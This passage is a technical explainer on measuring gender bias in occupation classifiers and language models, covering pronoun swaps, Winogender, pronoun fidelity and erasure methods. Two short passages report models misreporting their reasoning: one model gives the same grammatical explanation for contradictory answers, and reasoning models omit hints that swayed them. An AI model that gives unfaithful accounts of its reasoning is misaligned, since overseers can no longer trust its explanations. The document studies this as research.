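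Substantial gaps remained, which implies that the scrubbed biographies of men and women still differ. De-Arteaga and colleagues confirmed this by training classifiers to predict gender from the scrubbed text. They used 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations, so occupation gave no clue to gender. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

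The gender classifier gave the most attention to the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The occupation classifier also gave "women" more attention after scrubbing than before. Pruthi and colleagues found that attention weights are weak evidence of what a model relies on, but this increase would be expected if "women" had become a proxy for the missing pronouns. The five words could be deleted too, but so many others are slightly correlated with gender that deleting them all would leave very little text.

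De-Arteaga and colleagues also took the network they had trained on scrubbed text and ran it on biographies that still contained "she". The word was absent from its training data, yet the network gave "she" more attention than the network trained with pronouns did. They attribute this to the word embeddings, which place "she" near words that were in the training data. If developers scrub only the training data, the classifier may therefore still respond to pronouns in use.

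### Specialisms or gender norms

A gap in scrubbed text doesn't prove that a classifier uses gender at all. Suppose it finds 80% of the surgeons in one specialism and 50% of those in another, and treats men and women in each exactly alike. If 70% of the men but only 15% of the women work in the first specialism, it will find

$$0.70 \times 80\% + 0.30 \times 50\% = 71\%$$

of the men and

$$0.15 \times 80\% + 0.85 \times 50\% = 54.5\%$$

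of the women. These are the rates in the original study, reproduced without any reliance on gender. Real specialisms are unlikely to be this divided, and the swaps show that gender indicators do affect predictions. But De-Arteaga and colleagues grant that different specialisms, as well as different ways of describing oneself, may explain part of what remains after scrubbing.

In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) looked at differences among women instead. They define social norm bias as an association between a classifier's predictions and how closely people fit the norms of their group. To measure it, they trained a model to estimate from scrubbed text whether a biography had used "she", and used the estimate as a femininity score. Within each occupation, they correlated the women's scores with the probability the occupation classifier gave to their actual job. A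 negative correlation for surgeons would mean that the classifier is more confident about female surgeons whose biographies read like men's.

Finally, they correlated these results with the share of women in each occupation. A correlation of zero would mean no systematic bias of this kind. The table shows the results after they adjusted the classifiers to find the same share of men and women in every occupation.

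| Classifier | True positive rate gap | Social norm bias, all words | Social norm bias, irrelevant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Word embeddings | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| BERT | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |

The classifiers pass the group test perfectly, but for male-dominated jobs they still favour women who write like men, because the adjustment only sets a different threshold for each gender. With a lower threshold for female surgeons, the classifier identifies more of them as surgeons, but their ranking doesn't change, and those whose biographies look most typical of the job still come first. Some methods that change the training weakened the association between writing like men and being favoured.

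The last column is a check on the specialism problem. The word "computer" is slightly masculine in this data, but it is also relevant to identifying software engineers. Cheng and colleagues therefore recalculated the femininity scores using only words that were not significantly more common in the occupation. They conclude that the trends are the same, which is fair for the two simpler classifiers, but for BERT the association disappears. Either BERT's apparent bias came from words that are relevant to the job, or the reduced score, which predicted gender correctly only 61% of the time, was too weak to detect it.

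The specialism objection doesn't apply when the same biographies are tested with different names, because the careers described are then identical. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) took 270 biographies from each occupation, half of them about women, and removed names and pronouns. They then inserted each of 470 first names into every biography and asked four open language models for the person's occupation.

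Meta's Llama-3.1-8B recognised dietitians more often when their names were more female (a correlation of 0.68) and pastors less often (−0.55). The model labelled one sports-loving author of Christian devotionals a pastor under the names Luis and Logan and a journalist under Alejandra and Margarete. It labelled a dietitian whose biography mentioned "becoming a new mom" a personal trainer under the name Hunter. These results show that the models use names as evidence of occupation, but the correlations don't show how large the effect is. An and colleagues removed the pronouns, so the experiment can't show whether "she" would have the same influence as "Margarete".

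### Sampling error in the gap

A gap can also come from having too few people. The uncertainty in a true positive rate gap depends on the number of women $n_w$ and men $n_m$ who hold the job in the test set:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}_w(1-\text{TPR}_w)}{n_w} + \frac{\text{TPR}_m(1-\text{TPR}_m)}{n_m}}$$

Female surgeons make up about 0.5% of the biographies. If 30% of a 10,000-biography sample were set aside for testing, the test set would include only about 15 female surgeons and 90 male surgeons. At the original study's rates, the standard error of the gap would be 14 points, so a gap of −16.5 points would have a margin of error of about 27 points either way. The full test set has roughly 500 female surgeons, which reduces the margin to about five points. The original result for surgeons is therefore secure, but a company auditing its own classifier on a few thousand texts could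 easily get the direction of the gap wrong.

In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Risser and colleagues (2023) trained 200 copies of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on samples of 10,000 to 120,000 biographies, with 50 samples of each size. Most of the models trained on the smaller samples showed a gap against female surgeons, but some showed one in their favour.

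They found that group parity was more stable. This measure compares the shares of all men and all women whom the classifier labels as surgeons, whatever their real jobs. They recommend it for small samples, but it is stable partly because surgeons are only about 3% of the dataset, which limits the gap to a few points. Group parity also reflects real differences in occupation, so even a perfect classifier would label a larger share of men than women as surgeons here, with a gap of over four points.

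Jourdan and colleagues also tested a form of scrubbing suited to models that need complete sentences. They renamed everyone Camille and used the same gender's pronouns in every biography. The true positive rate gap for surgeons shrank, but the gap in predictive parity grew. Predictive parity compares how often the label "surgeon" is correct for men and for women. Without pronouns to distinguish men from women, the model labelled more women as surgeons, so it correctly identified more female surgeons but also mislabelled more women who weren't surgeons.

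Almost exactly half of the physicians are women, yet the model correctly identified a larger share of the female physicians than of the male ones, and neutralising the pronouns widened that gap. An audit that checked only for disadvantages to women would have missed it.

Sampling error also inflates the root mean square gap, which many studies use to summarise all occupations in one number. It is calculated by squaring each occupation's gap, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Squaring stops positive and negative gaps from cancelling out, but it also stops random errors from doing so. If a classifier that correctly identifies 72% of both men and women in every occupation were tested on ten men and ten women per occupation, its root mean square gap would be around 20 percentage points from chance alone.

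### Current language models

Today's language models can classify the biographies without training on the task. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models 30,000 biographies and a list of the 28 occupations. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) reports results for GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and for an open model from Meta. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) covers another Meta model on a reduced version of the dataset.

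| Model | Accuracy | How the study measures the gap | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.0% | Difference in overall accuracy | 2.9 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | Difference in overall accuracy | 5.0 points |
| Llama-3.1 | 72.4% | Difference in overall accuracy | 7.2 points |
| Llama-3.1 | 72.4% | Root mean square over occupations | 28.5 points |
| Gemma2-9B | 74.6% | Distance between predicted job distributions | 23.5 points |
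| Qwen3-8B | 66.8% | Distance between predicted job distributions | 20.7 points |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 28.7% | Distance between predicted job distributions | 13.3 points |

Llama-3.1 appears twice, with gaps that differ by a factor of four. Overall accuracy can hide large gaps within occupations if some favor men and others favor women, because they cancel out. If a model correctly identifies 90% of male and 70% of female surgeons, and 70% of male and 90% of female nurses, its overall accuracy can be 80% for both genders. Llama-3.1's overall accuracy was 76.4% for women and 69.2% for men. The 28.5-point gap therefore better reflects how it treats people within an occupation, but sampling error from the reduced dataset may have inflated it.

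Kher and colleagues' distances measure the gap between the jobs a model predicts for all men and those it predicts for all women. Even a perfect model would have a gap, because men and women in the dataset hold different jobs. The model with the smallest gap, SmolLM2-1.7B, was right less often than a program that labels everyone a professor, which would score 30% and have no gap.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether Llama-3.1-8B assigns a given occupation at different rates to men and women whose real jobs are in the same sector. This is more informative than comparing all men with all women, but even a perfect model would show a gap in a sector that includes both surgeons and nurses. Only comparing men and women within each occupation avoids this problem.

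We can't tell from these figures whether newer models have smaller gaps than the classifiers of 2019. The studies use different measures and samples, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The newer models may also have been trained on some of the biographies, including the opening sentences that state the occupation, because developers commonly train on Common Crawl. A model that has memorized a surgeon's job title can predict it without a shortcut, so its gap could be smaller here than on new texts.

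### Biographies and job applications

De-Arteaga and colleagues chose the task because recruiters often look through personal websites to find out what someone does, and software could do this for them. A classifier that misses female surgeons could keep them from seeing a job advertisement. But an application usually states the applicant's occupation, and the researchers removed the sentence that states it from each biography. Recruiters also have to judge how good a surgeon someone is, and the dataset has no labels for skill.

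The labels are also a little uncertain, because the dataset gives each person only the title that came first. Many surgeons at teaching hospitals are also professors. When a classifier labels a female surgeon a professor, it may be describing her other job correctly, so some of the errors behind the gap would not count as errors to a recruiter. But these second jobs can't explain why replacing "she" with "he" changes some of these predictions from professor to surgeon.

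People with online biographies also differ from the overall workforce. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this is unlikely to undermine their findings. That seems right about the existence of the gaps, since the classifiers treat men and women in this dataset differently. But the difference could affect the size of the gaps, because online biographies may exaggerate the link between "he" and "surgeon".

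## Test sentences that differ only in the pronoun

A pronoun swap in a biography tests a classifier on a text with many other clues, some of which still reveal the person's gender. Researchers can get a cleaner comparison by writing short sentences themselves, one with "she" and an otherwise identical one with "he". They give both to a model and compare the outputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such tests contrastive evaluations. The simplest summary is the share of the n pairs on which a model f changes its answer:

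$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{\text{she}}) \neq f(x_i^{\text{he}})\big]$$

The method works only if both sentences have the same correct answer. In pronoun resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to, swapping the pronoun can change the answer, as it did with Anna and David. Test writers avoid this by mentioning two people whose gender isn't specified and making the rest of the sentence determine the answer.

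### Choosing between two people

Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) built a test set of this kind, called Winogender, in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. One of its sentences begins "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she". "She" is the paramedic if the sentence ends with "knew it was too late", and the passenger if it ends with "was already dead". Neither answer changes if "he" replaces "she".

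The set covers 60 occupations. Each occupation appears with two endings, two versions of the other person ("the passenger" or just "someone") and three pronouns, which makes 720 sentences. Ten crowd workers answered each sentence, and the majority chose the intended answer for 718 of them.

Three publicly available systems did much worse. One followed hand-written rules, one used statistics about words, and one was a neural network. The occupation is the correct answer in half of the sentences, whichever pronoun they contain.

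| System | Flip rate, "he" and "she" | "He" linked to the occupation | "She" linked to the occupation | "They" linked to the occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 68% | 72% | 29% | 1% |
| Statistical | 28% | 71% | 63% | 50% |
| Neural | 13% | 87% | 80% | 36% |

A flip rate needs to be reported with accuracy, because a system can have a low flip rate without understanding the sentences. A program that always chose the occupation would have a flip rate of zero and be wrong half the time. The neural system, which has the lowest flip rate, nearly always chose the occupation. Its accuracy on sentences with "he" or "she" was between 37% and 51%, depending on the pronoun and on whether the answer went against the occupation's usual gender.

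The systems' preferences also followed and exaggerated employment patterns. Women were 38.5% of American managers at the time but only about 5% of the managers mentioned in a web news collection that the systems drew on. None of the three systems linked a female pronoun to a manager. As Rudinger and colleagues point out, a system that has to choose one person can turn a difference in percentages into an absolute rule.

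Zhao and colleagues published a similar test, WinoBias, in the same year. Each of its 3,160 sentences mentions two occupations. In some, only knowledge of the world suggests who the pronoun refers to, as in "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients". In others, grammar determines this, as in "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", where "him" can't be the secretary because English would then require "himself".

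WinoBias remained difficult for much later models. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) reports a test by Kapoor and Narayanan in which GPT-4 got 26% of the questions wrong when the correct answer went against a stereotype and 8% when it fitted one. GPT-3.5 got 34% and 12% wrong.

### Identical training, different reliance

These scores describe particular trained models, and D'Amour and colleagues tested how much such scores change when training is repeated. They trained a large version of BERT from scratch five times on the same text, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. They then trained each of the five models on pronoun resolution 20 separate times, again with different seeds.

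The resulting 100 models were almost equally good at the task, with accuracies of 96.0% to 96.5% on the standard test. On the Winogender sentences, the researchers measured how much the pronoun changed the probability that a model gave to each occupation o:

$$d_o = P(o \mid \text{she}) - P(o \mid \text{he})$$

They then correlated these differences with the share of women in each occupation. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across copies of one model. Those for the three 2018 systems, which worked in entirely different ways, ranged from 0.31 to 0.55, so the copies differed about as much as a set of hand-written rules and a neural network.

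The spread was even wider on another task, in which models scored how similar two sentences are. The test compared whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". Among models of similar accuracy, the correlation between these preferences and employment ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. As with the gender gaps in biographies, these correlations don't show how large a model's preferences are.

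In pronoun resolution, the rank correlation between accuracy and reliance on gender was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. A developer who trains several copies of a model and keeps the most accurate one is therefore choosing its gender bias more or less at random. The developer could instead keep the least biased copy with almost no loss of accuracy.

Models that shared a pretraining seed tended to have similar correlations. A company that downloads a pretrained model may inherit a strong or weak correlation that its own training doesn't remove. Because a good result for one copy is poor evidence about another, an auditor has to test the exact model in use and retest it after every retraining.

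When a training method seems to improve a model, the improvement may be due to a lucky random seed. To help researchers check for this, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 copies of BERT that differ only in their seeds. They recommend comparing each copy with a version of itself to which the method has been applied, and their statistical method accounts for the limited number of both copies and test sentences.

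### Language models and ambiguous sentences

Kotek and colleagues suspected that WinoBias was already in the training data of large language models, so they wrote 15 new sentence patterns. They made the sentences ambiguous, so that in "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", "she" could be either person. Swapping the two occupations and the pronouns gave 60 sentences, and they asked each of four language models about every sentence three times.

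With "she", the models were on average 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation. With "he", they were 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one. They mentioned the ambiguity only 5% of the time. In control sentences such as "John, the nurse, phoned Mary, the doctor", the models matched the pronoun to the right name at least 97% of the time, so they could go against the stereotype when the names made the referent clear.

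These ratios don't measure how strongly a model associates "she" with nurses. Suppose 90% of nurses and 40% of doctors are women, and either is equally likely to be late. The probability that "she" is the nurse is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69%, but a model that always gave the likelier answer would choose the nurse every time. Unlike an error on a Winogender sentence, this guess is reasonable, but presenting it as certain is misleading. Kotek and colleagues argue that a model should answer that the sentence is ambiguous. When they asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person, three of the models mostly answered that it could, while the fourth answered that it couldn't 72% of the time.

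The models' explanations were also unreliable. In one sentence, a teaching assistant reminds a professor that "he" can't go home until the grading is done. A model chose the professor and explained that "he" refers to the closest noun. When the pronoun was "she", it chose the teaching assistant and gave the same explanation, although the professor was still closer. More than a fifth of the explanations appealed to grammar, which can't settle an ambiguous sentence. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of whether it relied on the pronoun.

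Newer models that write out their reasoning before answering have a similar weakness. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that openly available reasoning models often don't mention hints that influenced their answers. The rate at which they mentioned such hints differed by 50 percentage points between the highest and lowest models. The study didn't test gender.

Training in step-by-step reasoning seems to help models with pronouns. Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, compared six open models with versions trained on worked solutions, mostly in mathematics, code and logic. Average accuracy on six pronoun tests rose by 31% in relative terms, but most models still scored only just above chance on the tests where guessing gives a meaningful baseline. Part of the gain came from following instructions better. The one model that already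 had instruction training gained less and got worse on two of the tests. Some of the reasoning that led to correct answers relied on gender stereotypes.

In April 2025, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts as journalism or comedy (*ProText*, 2026). When a text used "he" or "she" for its main character, the models changed the person's gender less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gendered pronoun that fitted the stereotype, such as "she" for a nurse. If the noun for the character suggested neither gender, the models tended to choose "he".

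Error rates were highest for titles and family terms, though some of these errors are debatable. If the original text uses no pronoun for "Mrs Thompson", the scoring rule counts introducing "she" as a mistake, even though most readers would do the same. Replacing a "they" that the author chose is a clearer mistake.

Much as in 2023, models follow explicit information and fill gaps with stereotypes. None of these later studies reused the original 60 sentences, so they can't show whether the ratios of 6.8 and 3.4 have fallen. They also test models from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently.

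### Keeping to a stated pronoun

Most of these tests use only "he" and "she". But some people use singular "they" or a newer pronoun such as "xe", and a model that writes about them has to use the pronoun given for them in the text. Researchers call this pronoun fidelity.

An early test, MISGENDERED, states a person's pronouns and then leaves a blank for the model to fill. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) report that models from before 2023 scored 75.9% on the original test for "he" and "she", 31.0% for "they" and 7.6% for newer pronouns. They extended the test and ran it on five newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4. Accuracy improved notably for "he", "she" and "they", but remained inconsistent for newer pronouns.

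*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that many models replace newer pronouns with "he" or "she". GPT-4o and Claude 4 were among the better models, but Claude 4 often changed pronouns to match the gender it associated with the person, even though someone who has stated their pronouns would want them kept.

When a text contains only one pronoun, a model can fill in a blank correctly by repeating it, so a high score may only show that the model can copy. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) therefore added sentences that refer to another person with a different pronoun. They tested 37 model variants on a dataset called RUFF. Without the added sentences, the models mostly reused the right pronoun, though they did significantly worse with "she", "they" and newer pronouns than with "he". Adding one such sentence reduced accuracy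 by 34%, while humans made almost no errors.

A model's errors can show which shortcut it used. Suppose a text calls a technician "they", then mentions a customer who "had slept deeply" and calls her "she", then leaves a blank for a pronoun referring to the technician. The correct answer is "they". A model that repeats the latest pronoun will answer "she", and one that follows the stereotype that technicians are men will answer "he".

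Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used such texts to look for the three tendencies inside open language models. They found all three in the same models. No single tendency explained the answers, but a weighted combination of them accounted for at least 91% of each model's predictions. A model that gives the correct pronoun may therefore still be influenced by a stereotype that favors the wrong one, and in a more complicated text that stereotype could determine the answer.

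German nouns also mark gender. "Die Tierärztin" can only be a female vet, so a model has a second clue to the pronoun. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) found nearly perfect agreement between traditional nouns and pronouns, even when the text hadn't yet used a pronoun. But sentences about a second person sharply reduced accuracy, and in 57% to 95% of the errors, the model repeated that person's pronoun.

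Across all texts with an introduction, the models scored 66.5% for the German pronoun "er" (he) and 63.2% for "sie" (she), not a significant difference. The gap between "he" and "she" in English may therefore arise because little else in an English sentence marks gender. Scores for two newer German pronouns differed widely, at 66.7% for "xier" and 23.5% for "en", so newness alone doesn't explain the errors.

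### Pairs for models that give a score

Sentiment and toxicity classifiers usually produce a score, and changing a pronoun can shift the score without changing the label. The Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad published in 2018, tests this by filling templates such as "___ feels angry" with "she", "he", or another word or name that indicates gender. They ran the sentences through 219 sentiment systems and found that several consistently gave slightly higher scores to sentences about one gender.

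The usual summary is the average difference between the two scores:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s(x_i^{\text{she}}) - s(x_i^{\text{he}})\big]$$

Opposite effects can cancel out in this average, as they can with accuracy gaps across occupations. Averaging the absolute differences instead would count random variation as bias.

A small difference in score matters mainly near the threshold where the label changes. Suppose a toxicity filter removes comments that score above 0.5, and "she" adds 0.02 to every score. Only comments that scored between 0.48 and 0.5 with "he" would change labels. They would make up 2% of all comments if scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, but almost none if nearly all scores were close to 0 or 1. A developer can't use the templates alone to determine which case applies.

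Reward models, which score candidate answers while developers train a language model, can be tested in much the same way. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 of them on Winogender. Six leaned towards male pronouns, four leaned towards female ones, and six showed no measurable lean. The paper also used StereoSet, which offers a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation of a text. There, 12 of the 16 tended to score the gender-stereotyped continuation higher, including three of the six that showed no lean on Winogender.

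This disagreement can arise because a model can prefer stereotypes without favouring either pronoun overall, for example by favouring "she" for nurses and "he" for surgeons. The size of a score difference can also mislead. One of the reward models had an average absolute difference of 27, mostly because its scores have no fixed range.

### From test sentences to real text

Even the larger test sets contain few independent sentences. Winogender has 240 pairs that differ only in "he" and "she", so the neural system's flip rate of 13% has a margin of error of about four points. If pairs that share a template give the same result, there are effectively only 120, and the margin is about six points. Each occupation has only four pairs, far too few to show how a system treats surgeons, for example. Kotek and colleagues asked each model 180 questions, but these came from only 15 patterns.

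The test sentences can also contain mistakes. In *WinoPron*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) found that Winogender contained typographical errors and sentences that broke its own rules, and that it treated different forms of a pronoun as equivalent. After correcting these problems, they found that every model they tested did worse on object forms such as "him" than on other forms. Grammatical difficulty can therefore look like gender bias in a test that mixes the forms.

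The choice of occupations also affects the average. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that the mix of occupations in WinoBias differs significantly from the American workforce, and advises caution in applying WinoBias results to real use. The same model can also look fair on one test and biased on another. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), which compares how well models' confidence matches their accuracy, GPT-J-6B was among the fairest models on WinoBias but had a notable gender imbalance on Winogender.

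Published test sentences may end up in a model's training data. WinoBias is available online, and Kapoor and Narayanan thought it very likely that the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 included it. If the models had memorised some of the answers, they could be more biased on new sentences than on WinoBias. Kotek and colleagues printed only one of the four versions of each of their test sentences to make it less likely that models would be trained on them, but anyone can reconstruct the others from their description.

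A more basic problem is that a model's scores for prepared sentences may not match what it writes. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of testing whether a model keeps to a stated pronoun. One checks which pronoun the model assigns the highest probability in a blank, and the other which pronoun it uses when it continues the text. The two gave conflicting results in 20.2% of cases.

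Two unrelated tests would agree about 80% of the time if each found errors in a random 11% of cases, because both would usually find no error. On MISGENDERED, the correlation between the two verdicts was indeed close to zero for nearly every model and pronoun. Reading 2,400 of the models' texts also revealed behaviour that automatic checks miss, such as avoiding pronouns or adding other gendered words.

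Subramonian and colleagues cite research by Lum and colleagues, who found that short template tests did not predict bias in longer texts such as stories and language exercises. Rudinger and colleagues say that Winogender can show gender bias in a system but can't prove its absence. A developer whose occupation classifier passes such a test would still need to test it by swapping the pronouns in the biographies it has to classify.

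## Finding and removing gender information inside a model

Pronoun swaps leave other gendered words, such as "husband", in the text, and salience methods only estimate what a model used. Researchers can avoid both problems by changing the numbers that a network computes between input and output. If they could remove all the gender information from the network, whichever words it came from, any change in the output would show how much the classifier had relied on that information.

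Finding gender information inside a network isn't enough to show that a classifier relies on it. A language model may encode a person's gender for grammar, while the occupation classifier built on top of it doesn't use that information.

### Tracing an actor's name through GPT-2

GPT-2 keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has several attention heads and an MLP. The attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP is a small network that transforms the numbers at each token separately. The classifier computes its prediction from the numbers at the last token.

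Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find which of these parts carry the effect of the actors' names they had inserted into film reviews. The method runs the model three times.

1. Run the model on a positive review containing the actor linked to negative reviews, and record the output.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same gender and length, and store what each part computes.
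3. Run it on the first version again, but replace one part's output with the stored value from the second run.

If the third run gives a very different result from the first, that part carried much of the name's effect. The measure is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two labels. For any internal list of numbers $z$, the contribution to this difference is

$$LD(z) = z \cdot (u_A - u_B)$$

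where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the lists that the model uses to score the two label tokens.

Across 200 reviews, a few attention heads in the last layers, which Eshuijs and colleagues call Label Heads, had the largest direct effect. The most important one paid more attention to the planted name than to random names and pushed more strongly towards a label when the planted name was present. A second round of patching traced the information these heads receive back to the MLPs, mainly the one in the first layer. The researchers think this early MLP adds what the model has learned about the name to the name's representation, and the Label Heads then copy the result to the end of the text.

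GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations at the name can't reflect anything that comes later. If a reviewer names the actor and then praises the film, the push towards "negative" exists before the model processes the praise.

To check the circuit, the researchers took positive reviews containing a random name and replaced only the circuit's activity with the activity the planted name produces. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the reviews contained the planted name itself. By their calculation, the circuit reproduced 57% of the name's effect in positive reviews and 69% in negative reviews, where the name raises accuracy. The rest of the effect must come through other parts of the network.

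They then switched off the Label Heads.

| Test reviews | Label Heads | Actor linked to positive | Original actor | Actor linked to negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | on | 97.7% | 82.5% | 62.9% |
| Positive | off | 89.4% | 82.2% | 81.4% |
| Negative | on | 31.6% | 72.5% | 88.7% |
| Negative | off | 61.8% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

After the remedy, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points, down from 30, and accuracy on the original reviews barely changed. Naming the actor linked to negative reviews now lowers accuracy on positive reviews by less than a point, but naming the actor linked to positive reviews still lowers accuracy on negative ones by 11 points. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that later heads can compensate for heads that are switched off.

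The circuit also gave them a new salience method, Head-based Token Attribution. For each head $h$ with a large effect on the label, it multiplies the attention $A^h_{T,i}$ that the last token $T$ pays to token $i$ by the label information the head would copy from there:

$$\text{HTA}_i = \sum_{h} A^{h}_{T,i}\cdot LD\big(x_i W^{h}\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of numbers at token $i$, and $W^h$ describes how the head transforms it. The method was about as good as LIME at ranking planted names above random ones, and it left a wider gap between their scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. It also needs only one run of the model, while LIME needs thousands. But when a model uses context properly, the method may highlight a full stop where the model has gathered information from the whole sentence.

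The effect of a name that was frequent in training depended on a few parts of the network, while the effect of a rare name was spread across many. Pronouns are very frequent, so their effect on an occupation label might also pass through a few heads. But GPT-2 uses pronouns for many other purposes, so switching off a head that handles them could do more damage than switching off one that responds to an actor's name.

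### Erasing the direction that predicts gender

Gender can reach a classifier through hundreds of words, which makes it hard to trace one word at a time. Linear erasure targets gender itself. It treats the network's representation of a biography as a point $x$ in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts gender from the score $w \cdot x + b$. The vector $w$ gives the direction in which that score rises. Subtracting the part of $x$ that lies along $w$ removes what the probe was using:

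$$x' = x - \frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

For example, if $w = (3, 4)$ and $x = (2, 1)$, then $w \cdot x$ is 10 and $w \cdot w$ is 25. The new point is $x' = (2, 1) - 0.4 \times (3, 4) = (0.8, -0.6)$, and $w \cdot x'$ is zero. The projection makes this product zero for every biography, so the probe gives them all the same score.

After one direction is removed, a new probe can often still recover gender from another. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore repeatedly train a new probe on what remains and project out its direction, a method they call iterative nullspace projection. When gender has two values, each round removes one dimension. The projections combine into a single matrix that one can apply to new texts.

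Many rounds of projection may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) recommends a single projection that removes the direction between the average point for women and the average point for men. In experiments on gender, this blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection and disturbed the remaining information less. Repeated projection did better on one test of biased word associations.

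A property of averages explains why one projection can be enough. Suppose that, after the edit, both genders have the same average point $\mu$. For any linear probe and any convex loss $\ell$, such as cross-entropy, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w\cdot x+b,\,z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w\cdot \mu+b,\,z)\big]$$

where $z$ is the person's gender. The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives everyone the same score. No linear probe can therefore achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the text. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, equalises the averages in one calculation and moves the points as little as possible while doing so.

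This guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose that, along one remaining dimension, half the women are at −1, half are at 1, and all the men are at 0. Both averages are 0, but a rule based on distance from zero identifies everyone's gender. Even a cut-off at 0.5 is right 75% of the time if there are equal numbers of men and women, because the guarantee covers average loss, not accuracy. If someone erases gender in the middle of a network, the later, nonlinear layers could still use such a trace.

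Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, go after these traces by using a neural network as the probe. If $f(x)$ is the log odds that this probe gives to one gender, their method moves each point towards the surface where the odds are even:

$$x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

For a linear probe without a constant term, this is the same projection as before, but for a nonlinear probe the direction varies from point to point, so the researchers repeat the step. Even when this works against one neural probe, another might still detect gender.

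All these methods need examples that break the link between gender and occupation, such as female professors and male nurses. If every professor in the data is a man and every nurse is a woman, the line from the average man to the average woman is also the line from the average professor to the average nurse. Erasing it to remove gender would also hide occupation from a linear classifier.

### Deleting features that a person recognises

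*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method designed for this situation, called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). Instead of using gender labels, a person examines what the network responds to.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a sum of more specific features:

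$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature in the current text, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises this error and the total strength of the features, so only a few of the many thousands are active at once. In a test on occupation features, autoencoder features scored 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability and neurons scored 36.0, though the raters were machine learning researchers.

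Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, using only male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios. They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's loss, and selected the 67 features with the largest effects. They then looked at the texts that activated each feature most strongly to decide whether it was relevant to the job. Many features detected gendered pronouns or names. One responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely as the next word. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN", so they kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant and deleted them.

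They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is the share of cases in which the classifier labels a man "professor" or a woman "nurse", so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
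| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

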